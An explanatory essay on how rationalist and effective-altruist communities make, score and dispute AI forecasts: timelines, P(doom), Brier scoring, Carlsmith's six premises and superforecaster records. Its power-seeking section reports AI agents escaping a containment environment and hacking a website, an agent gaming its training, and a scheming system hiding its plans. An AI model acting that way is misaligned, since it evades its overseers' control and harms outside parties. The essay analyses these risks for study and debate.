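# How the rationalist and effective-altruist communities defend, revise and criticise their AI forecasts

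## What do these communities forecast, and how can a forecast be judged?

The rationalist and effective-altruist communities put dates and probabilities on the arrival of advanced AI and on the harm it might do. Their forecasts range from a single year or percentage to a long month-by-month story. Readers use them to choose careers, donors use them to direct grants, and newspapers put them in headlines. Critics, including some members of these communities, doubt whether the numbers mean anything and whether the forecasters deserve to be taken seriously.

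The rationalist community grew up around a few blogs in the late 2000s. Its members try to reason better, are drawn to probability theory, and took an early interest in AI. The team that runs its main forum, LessWrong, traces the site's origins to the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and says its main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money and working lives, using evidence and reasoning to choose among causes. Those causes include global health, animal welfare and the risk of an AI catastrophe. Much of the movement's money and labour now goes to reducing the AI risk.

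The two communities overlap heavily, and much of their arguing happens on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, which opened in 2014 and has the support of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the forum's own topic page, *Effective Altruism Forum*. The forecasting itself has largely moved into specialised organisations:

- Metaculus runs an online platform that collects probabilities from its users and combines them into a crowd forecast; thousands of its questions have resolved.
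- The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk, and builds on the work of its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* explains.
- Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models, and now also tests models and forecasts AI's economic effects, as Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* recounts.
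- The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes scenarios, including AI 2027, and maintains an interactive forecasting model.

Some of these organisations would object to being called "rationalist" or "EA". Epoch AI, for example, stresses its neutrality, but it announced itself on the EA Forum and, in its early work, collaborated closely with Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA causes.

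### Four kinds of forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast, ideally a whole probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level. That level differs between forecasts. Epoch's founders set out to forecast transformative AI, which they defined as AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. Others forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project also forecasts narrower milestones, such as the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A timeline is of little use unless it defines its milestone, because the choice of milestone can shift the date by years.

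Timeline forecasts can be scored, but this takes a long time, and conditions attached to them can make scoring harder. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, provided there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone means roughly that a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human research team in the world working without AI. If companies or governments do slow down, either the forecast will go unscored or people will dispute whether the slowdown was "substantial".

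P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, reported Kokotajlo's figure as about 70% on the current path. Nobody can score this forecast in the ordinary way, because no one would be left to score it after extinction, and there is no agreed date for scoring it if extinction doesn't happen. The condition "on the current path" makes scoring harder still, because the path may change. FRI's EA Forum profile, *Forecasting Research Institute*, lists methods for "resolving unresolvable" questions among its research aims. Metaculus, in *Predictions as Public Works Project*, argued that even forecasts that may never be scorable would benefit from being aggregated, with more weight on the better forecasters. The weighting helps only if skill on scorable questions carries over to unscorable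 ones.

Near-term benchmark forecasts are much easier to grade. The forecaster predicts what score the best AI system will get on a fixed test by a fixed date, and the result is known a few months or years later. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in July 2022 that he "(and the crowd) badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", a set of competition mathematics problems and a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that he then moved his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050. The test scores showed that his benchmark forecast was wrong, but how many years a surprising score should take off a timeline is a matter of judgement.

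*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario, a dated story that follows a fictional AI company from mid-2025 until its systems surpass humans at everything. The writers aim for predictive accuracy but acknowledge that they depict one of many possible futures. Scorers have to judge a scenario's claims separately rather than grade it as a whole, because at least one of its many details will very likely be wrong. Even twenty independent claims that are each 90% likely have only about a 12% chance of all coming true. In the text that Manuel, a member of the EA Forum, reposted there, the stock market rises 30% in 2026 and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington late that year. Anyone can check both claims when the year is over. Because the individual claims carry no probabilities, a scorer can count hits and misses but can't tell how confident the writers were in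 each. The writers do say that their forecast is better grounded through 2026 than after it. In 2027, the story's AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans. The writers think the pace could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, so that year of progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### Why the numbers matter

People plan their finances, careers and grants around these dates. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because by then his probability of AGI would reach about 50%. A student who expects AGI in 2028 has little reason to start a six-year doctorate in AI safety, which may be the best option for a student who expects it in 2050. The expected date also affects whether a grantmaker funds people who can produce something this year or a university department that will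 take ten years to build.

The blogger Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it counts on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. This is sensible, so a plan should account for the full range of a forecast as well as its central estimate.

The AI Futures Project also uses its team's forecasting record to raise money. In its funding appeal on the website Manifund, it describes a donation as a bet on the team, and cites Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about chatbots and reasoning models and Lifland's first place on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard. Donors have good reason to ask for a record, but this gives forecasters a financial interest in how people read theirs.

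### Median and mode

A headline about a forecast usually gives only one year, such as the median or modal year. The median year is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The modal year is the single most likely year. The two tend to differ for AI timelines because there is a limit to how soon AI can arrive, but it could be decades late, which gives the distribution a long tail.

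A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years and "never". Her mode is 2027, the most likely single year, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. Her cumulative probability is 40% at the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029, so her median is 2029.

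AI 2027 used its team's modal year at publication, and their medians were somewhat later, as the team explained in a note of November 2025. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the team published a new model, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every parameter is set to its median. That date is neither a mode nor a median of the forecast, and it can be far from the median found by running the model many times with varied parameters. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so counting from 2027 overstates the delay by a year. The AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong but took part of the blame, because the team had not displayed its old medians prominently.

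### Keeping score

To grade a forecast, someone must first decide whether the event happened. Forecasters call this decision the resolution, and a good question states the criteria for it in advance. "AGI by 2030", for example, can't be resolved until someone specifies which tasks count, how well the system must do them, and who decides.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance will happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Good calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts informative, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing new.

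The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast that is certain and right gets 0, one that is certain and wrong gets 1, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. The score for a whole record is the average of its forecasts' scores.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the true probability is q but announces p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when she announces what she believes. Both exaggeration and timidity therefore worsen her expected score, provided that the question resolves. P(doom) forecasts are never scored, so neither is penalised.

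### One passed date

Suppose two people forecast whether an event will happen by the end of 2027. Forecaster A gives it a 30% chance and Forecaster B gives it 5%. The year ends and the event hasn't happened.

A's Brier score is 0.30² = 0.09 and B's is 0.05² = 0.0025, which is thirty-six times lower. It is more useful to compare the probabilities they gave to what happened. B gave "no" a probability of 95% and A gave it 70%, so the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the outcome should shift an onlooker's odds between the two, is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. Someone who started with no preference should now favour B's view at about 1.4 to 1, which is 58% against 42%. Even if A's 30% was exactly right, B would get the better Brier score seven times out of ten.

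If the event had happened, the evidence would have been much stronger, favouring A by 6 to 1, because A gave it six times the probability that B did. With forecasters like these, the evidence usually favours the sceptic slightly and occasionally favours the other forecaster strongly. Several years without such an event therefore support the sceptic less than they seem to at the time.

The same arithmetic applies when a median passes. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, as Lifland and colleagues note. Imagine a sceptic who gave 10%. If 2029 opened with no such system, the ratio in the sceptic's favour would be 0.90/0.50, or 1.8 to 1. Even a person who had called it flatly impossible would get only 2 to 1. (An onlooker would probably learn more from how far AI had got by then than from the bare "no".)

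It therefore takes many resolved questions to tell which forecaster is better. Ten independent questions like the one about 2027, all resolving "no", would bring the ratio in B's favour to about 21 to 1, which would be useful evidence. But independent questions are hard to find. The answers to ten questions about what AI will do by the end of 2027 all depend largely on how fast AI progresses, so a forecaster will tend to be right or wrong on many of them together.

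### Criticising the number, the method and the forecaster

Someone who disputes a forecast's probability or date may accept nearly everything else about it. Zvi agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures Project thought it likely. The two estimates can only be tested against events, and by the arithmetic above, one year's events will be weak evidence for either.

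A forecast's method can be criticised before the forecast date arrives. The AI Futures Project's original model relied on time horizons, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these horizons describe benchmark tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in messy real work. He says he does not blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models. The forecasters themselves, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses": it is unclear what horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding, and people disagree strongly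 about how far the trend should accelerate. Whether the forecast year proves right is weak evidence about the method too, because both good and poor methods can produce either result.

Other critics focus on the forecasters, individually or as a group, and ask who joins these communities, what they gain from alarming forecasts, and how much they copy one another. Lifland has himself supplied evidence for this kind of criticism. Around 2021 he assumed that people in AI and AI safety lean towards short timelines, or enter the field because they have them. In mid-2024 his median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Zvi has little patience for going over old errors because he cares about what happens next. That is reasonable for readers who can assess the arguments directly, but most can't, so they defer, meaning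 they adopt another person's probability because of who that person is. For them, the forecaster's record and incentives matter a great deal. Evidence of herding is a reason to defer less to the group, but it doesn't make the arguments for an early date any better or worse.

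## Can anyone give a meaningful probability of AI catastrophe?

Nobody will ever score a P(doom), so forecasters who want others to act on one must justify it some other way. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed, agreed about the danger and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*. A writer at Fortune (2026) thought that Coxon's confidence and the quick agreement from a senior colleague showed how grave the situation was. But readers can know that both men are confident and well informed without knowing how Hubinger arrived at his figure.

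The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had made this complaint two years earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments shouldn't rely on anyone's probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic, and they think all three fail here.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by induction from similar past cases, known as a reference class. A car insurer, for example, looks at the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts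 and can extrapolate to large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would wreck agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and government. Forecasters are left with their own judgements, which differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone who had ranked near the top of a large forecasting tournament) gave 0.38%.

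### Alexander's defence of subjective probability

Some critics go further and say that it makes no sense to put a probability on a one-off event. The blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of AI 2027, answered them in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor published. He points out that everyone already calls such events likely or unlikely, and argues that percentages are clearer. Humans are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda Galaxy, but a percentage would better show how much these likelihoods differ. He puts the probability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

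He also denies that forecasters who give a number are claiming more knowledge than they have. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased, if she has no idea which way. People who want to know how much evidence is behind the 50% can ask the forecaster.

This is right, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If a 20% estimate can rest on a great deal of evidence or on almost none, a government should ask what this one rests on before it restricts anyone's freedom. They say they largely agree with Alexander about the principle, but object to the quality of these forecasts and their use in policy. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology (the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, which evidence should raise or lower), but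 the charge doesn't fit them because they don't reject subjective probability altogether.

Alexander is less convincing when he says that a person with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Someone equally ignorant could consider three outcomes (AI destroys the world, damages it or leaves it alone) and give each a probability of one third. This objection matters little, because he adds that nobody really has zero knowledge, since we know, for instance, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

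### Does forecasting skill carry over?

Alexander's best evidence is the record of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. He says that events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and that an oil trader who used their numbers would do better than one who guessed. So their numbers contain real information, even about events that happen only once, such as a particular election.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics but question what it shows about extinction. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, with no evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe her. They add that even a very long record wouldn't reveal the error that matters most here, a habit of exaggerating small risks. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate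 that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F gets the better Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily.

These numbers are huge because F and G forecast different events in this setup. Most of the events are ordinary, and luck on those outweighs the tiny difference on the rare ones. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, because they give identical answers whenever the true probability is above 1%. A tester would then need roughly a hundred thousand questions under either scoring rule. Only about a thousand of those concern events with a probability below 1%, and the tester could ask just those.

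A tester could detect gross exaggeration even sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that one in ten thousand is too high would take about 30,000 such questions, which is too many to test in practice.

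Samotsvety's forecasting record comes largely from questions that resolve within months or a few years. Nobody has shown that the same skill works on questions about losing control of a new kind of machine, though it may well carry over in part. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably keep doing so, provided the milestones are well defined. A good record on milestones is some reason to trust a forecaster about when powerful AI will arrive, but much less reason to trust her about whether people will be able to control it.

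### The Popperian objection

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, object to using such probabilities at all, in policy or elsewhere. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing and then trying to refute their guesses, and that evidence never makes a theory more probable. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, since anyone who could describe a future discovery in detail would already have made it. Whether AI destroys humanity depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet about how to build it and how to control it. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, Masrani and Chugg reply to Alexander's arguments one by one and say they aren't defending frequentism, the view that probabilities are only long-run frequencies.

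Popper's point about discoveries doesn't rule out probabilities, though. A drug company can't describe a drug that it hasn't found, but it can look up how often drugs that enter clinical trials end up on the market. AI forecasters have no such reference class, but that is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, so the Popperian argument seems to add little to theirs in this case.

Economists and many effective altruists would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the action with the highest total. Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes an alternative in which people suggest ideas and criticise them, repeating this more for decisions that matter more, and then choose the idea that best survives criticism. Much sensible policymaking works like this, but it is less clear how a government could use this method to decide what to spend. If everyone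 agrees that a safety rule would work and would cost $10 billion, they still have to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify the cost, and that is a question about probability even if nobody uses a number.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, showed his working, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of forecasters. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) considers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. It breaks the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last two columns show how the product of these probabilities changes if each one is moved by ten percentage points, with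 a cap at 100%.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 3. Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 30% |
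| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** | **1.6%** |

Ten points is a small disagreement on questions this vague, but adding ten points to nearly every premise multiplies Carlsmith's answer by about two and a half. If one person is ten points above him on those premises and another is ten points below, their answers differ almost eightfold.

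Carlsmith was open about this. In his replies under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), his EA Forum post on the report, he wrote that his low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He had two more general doubts. Very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI risk with were people who already worried about it. He published numbers anyway because phrases like "significant risk" give readers less to disagree with. (The AI 2027 team would later defend its own imperfect model on similar grounds.)

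In May 2022 Carlsmith doubled his total to above 10%. Adding eight percentage points to each premise, again capped at 100%, would be enough to produce this increase, so it did not require a large change of mind about any one premise. Superforecasters who later reviewed the same premises gave much lower estimates. When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, his estimate was still in double digits.

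The breakdown also shows that a good track record on AI timelines could support only part of the estimate. If a reader became certain of the first two premises, perhaps because AI companies already sell systems that plan and act, she could set both to 100% and keep Carlsmith's other numbers. The product would rise to 9.9%. Any further increase depends on the last four premises, where the evidence is thinnest and where even a perfect record on timelines may not give a forecaster any special insight.

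### Does multiplying bias the answer?

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's method had produced far too low a number. A 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that it won't happen, but to Bensinger the world looked like one where it would. He suspected what Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny probability.

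Carlsmith listed three ways that multiplying the probabilities of premises can go wrong. People dislike giving any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise pulls the total down. Someone who never goes above 90% will give ten certainties a joint probability of at most 35%. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. If AI has already proved hard to align and has done a trillion dollars of damage, the world is in a much worse position than it is today, and the fifth premise should get a probability that fits that world. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted that the product of his probabilities was therefore a lower bound, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two.

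To check for the first two problems, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was a weak test because he was already used to his original numbers. Using fewer premises also doesn't make the answer much more stable, since raising each of the three probabilities by ten percentage points increases the product from 4.6% to 10.1%.

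Gregory Lewis, another commenter, defended the practice. He said good forecasters often break a question into steps, though he couldn't recall using more than four himself. He thought this helps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. He also noted that it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, by listing many routes to catastrophe, finding each fairly plausible, and concluding too quickly that one of them must come true.

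Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, thought the framing pushed readers towards low probabilities. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland prefers to ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. On that framing, several things need to go right for humanity to be safe. Neither framing is the correct one, and a careful forecaster would try both and worry if the answers differed.

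Carlsmith expected that most people who rejected his total would disagree with his premises, not with multiplying them. Bensinger's estimate in the same discussion supports this. He put the chance of catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems to match top scientists in two unrelated hard sciences were about as opaque as the AI of 2020, and if nothing had already upended the world order. Carlsmith's last four premises, which cover roughly similar ground, multiply to about 10%. Correcting for the number of steps won't close a gap that large, because the two men disagree about how hard AI is to control.

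Alex Bates criticises such estimates from the other direction in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates puts the risk at about 1.6% and argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude, because a few very dangerous possibilities pull the average up. Bates therefore prefers to say that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. This is useful to know, but it doesn't replace the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% should act as if it is about 10%.

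### Would an AI want that much power?

The philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks many effective altruists exaggerate existential risks, attacks the third and fourth premises. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he grants that more power would help almost any agent achieve its goals. But the argument for catastrophe depends on a far stronger claim, that many AI agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with slightly wrong values could show similar restraint, since it would have to care remarkably little about what happens to humans before it would accept disempowering them to achieve its goals.

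The usual evidence that training could go so wrong comes from small failures. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such failures occur mostly in very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

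That last test is weak because it shows only that the model knows the right answer, and Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower people would have reason to hide its plan. Better evidence comes from how AI agents behave when they have tools and a task. Fortune reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and hacked the website Hugging Face. Hacking a website is still very far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that people who expect the second need an argument for it. He doesn't offer his own probability, but a reader persuaded to halve the probabilities of both the third and fourth premises would lower Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to about 1.3%.

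### Does "unreliable" mean "ignore"?

Defenders of these forecasts often reply that nobody can avoid having a number. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to pass a safety law, and the right choice depends on whether the risk is above some level.

A decision about regulation does imply a view about the chance of catastrophe, but only about whether it is above or below some threshold. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. If the government simply compares expected costs, it should adopt the rule if the chance is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the chance is lower than that, but it hasn't committed itself to a particular figure. Someone who puts the chance at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 3% can both vote for the rule without resolving their disagreement.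 If the rule cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and they would have to resolve it to agree on how to vote.

Sometimes people can agree on how much a policy would reduce the risk without agreeing on how large the risk is. A commenter under *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset*, an EA Forum post, observed that a measure that halves the odds halves them whether they were high or low. The commenter recommended robust decision-making, which means looking for options that do acceptably well across a wide range of assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

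Even an accurate probability of catastrophe wouldn't be enough to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people overvalue risk reduction partly because they forget the risks that come later. Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to 1/r, exactly one century more. If r is 20%, the expected future grows from four centuries to five. People who expect a very long future if humanity gets through the next few decades are assuming that the danger will then fall sharply, and they need to defend that assumption separately.

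Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor reject too much. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful to policymakers. One reason, according to the EA Forum's summary of her post, is accountability, since people can keep track of who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about progress, since they endorse milestone forecasts, but her argument applies to extinction forecasts only if skill at predicting progress carries over to predicting extinction.

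Their case is weaker when they reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader commenting under their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The question is fair, because "this policy would make extinction more likely" is itself a forecast about extinction. Their better argument is that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want to restrict AI must defend their numbers first. A person could accept this political principle while privately believing that the risk is 20%.

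## What do the title "superforecaster" and a good track record show about AI forecasts?

Readers who can't assess a forecaster's argument often go by her record. In debates about AI, they may hear that she is a "superforecaster", or that predictions she made years ago came true. Either is a sign of skill, but she may have shown that skill on questions that have little in common with the one she is answering now.

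### Where the title comes from

IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-led teams competed to use large crowds of volunteers to produce the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. After the second year IARPA stopped funding all but one of the teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the remaining team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people online. Each year the project identified its most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams with each other for the next year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

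Some of the top 2% in any year will have been lucky. If luck explained most of the group's success, its members would have slipped back towards the average the following year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, which is very hard to put down to luck alone. This isn't a clean test of individual talent, because by then they were working in elite teams, where they shared news and questioned each other more than other volunteers did, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes.

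*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25–40%, compared with 8–12% from training people. If that means a reduction in the average Brier score, superforecasters would score between 0.12 and 0.15 on questions where ordinary volunteers score 0.20. This is a large advantage, but the evidence for it comes from a forecasting tournament in which most questions resolved within about a year.

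Tetlock has been cautious about forecasting much further ahead. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, advise companies not to spend effort on predictions that seem impossible. In his earlier research on political experts, who forecast up to five years ahead, accuracy fell as the events became more distant. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and often to beat simple extrapolation. Tetlock thinks some reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did, and points out that the main results contained no data on forecasts beyond five years, so they couldn't show whether anyone can forecast that far ahead.

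### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

He did have a little data on longer forecasts. In 1988 he had asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely it was that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would openly acquire the bomb within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored them. They compared people who had worked professionally on the subject with well-educated generalists, and both with a rule that always gives change a 0% chance. These are the average Brier scores:

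| Years ahead | Nuclear: always 0% | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: experts | Borders: always 0% | Borders: generalists | Borders: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts did well even at 25 years. In cases where a country later acquired the bomb, they had given that outcome an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from the generalists. Expertise made no difference to the forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this may be because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody understands the politics of secession nearly as well. If so, expertise might help an AI forecaster predict how much computing power companies will have in five years, but help much less in predicting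 how governments will react to what the companies build.

The study is small and, by its own account, used slow-changing subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) counted as acquiring nuclear weapons, so the experts' success in spotting proliferators rests on those three cases. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. On that scale, someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 4% would probably both have answered 0%.

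None of these people were chosen for their forecasting records, so the study doesn't test whether a superforecaster's advantage lasts for 25 years. It does provide some evidence that long-range forecasting is possible and that knowing the subject sometimes helps.

It also contains a warning about forecasts of catastrophe. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. No one did, so the experts got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the experts would have scored worse than the generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. The same warning applies to superforecasters who give low probabilities of AI catastrophe, because their records come from a period without one.

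### The AI 2027 team's credentials

*AI 2027* says in its author list that Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting programme, and that Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier predictions about AI held up well. Scott Alexander cited both credentials when he presented the team in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Lifland's ranking shows that he is very good at forecasting the sort of question that appears on such sites and resolves in a reasonable time. It is a reason to take seriously his estimate of how likely an AI company is to reach some benchmark score next year, although even there he badly underestimated progress in 2022. It is much weaker evidence for AI 2027's central claim, that AI systems will take over AI research and then improve extremely fast, because nobody has ever scored a forecast of anything like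 that.

Kokotajlo's record is more directly about AI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. Alexander said "He got it all right", then immediately corrected himself: "Okay, not literally all".

### How good was "What 2026 Looks Like"?

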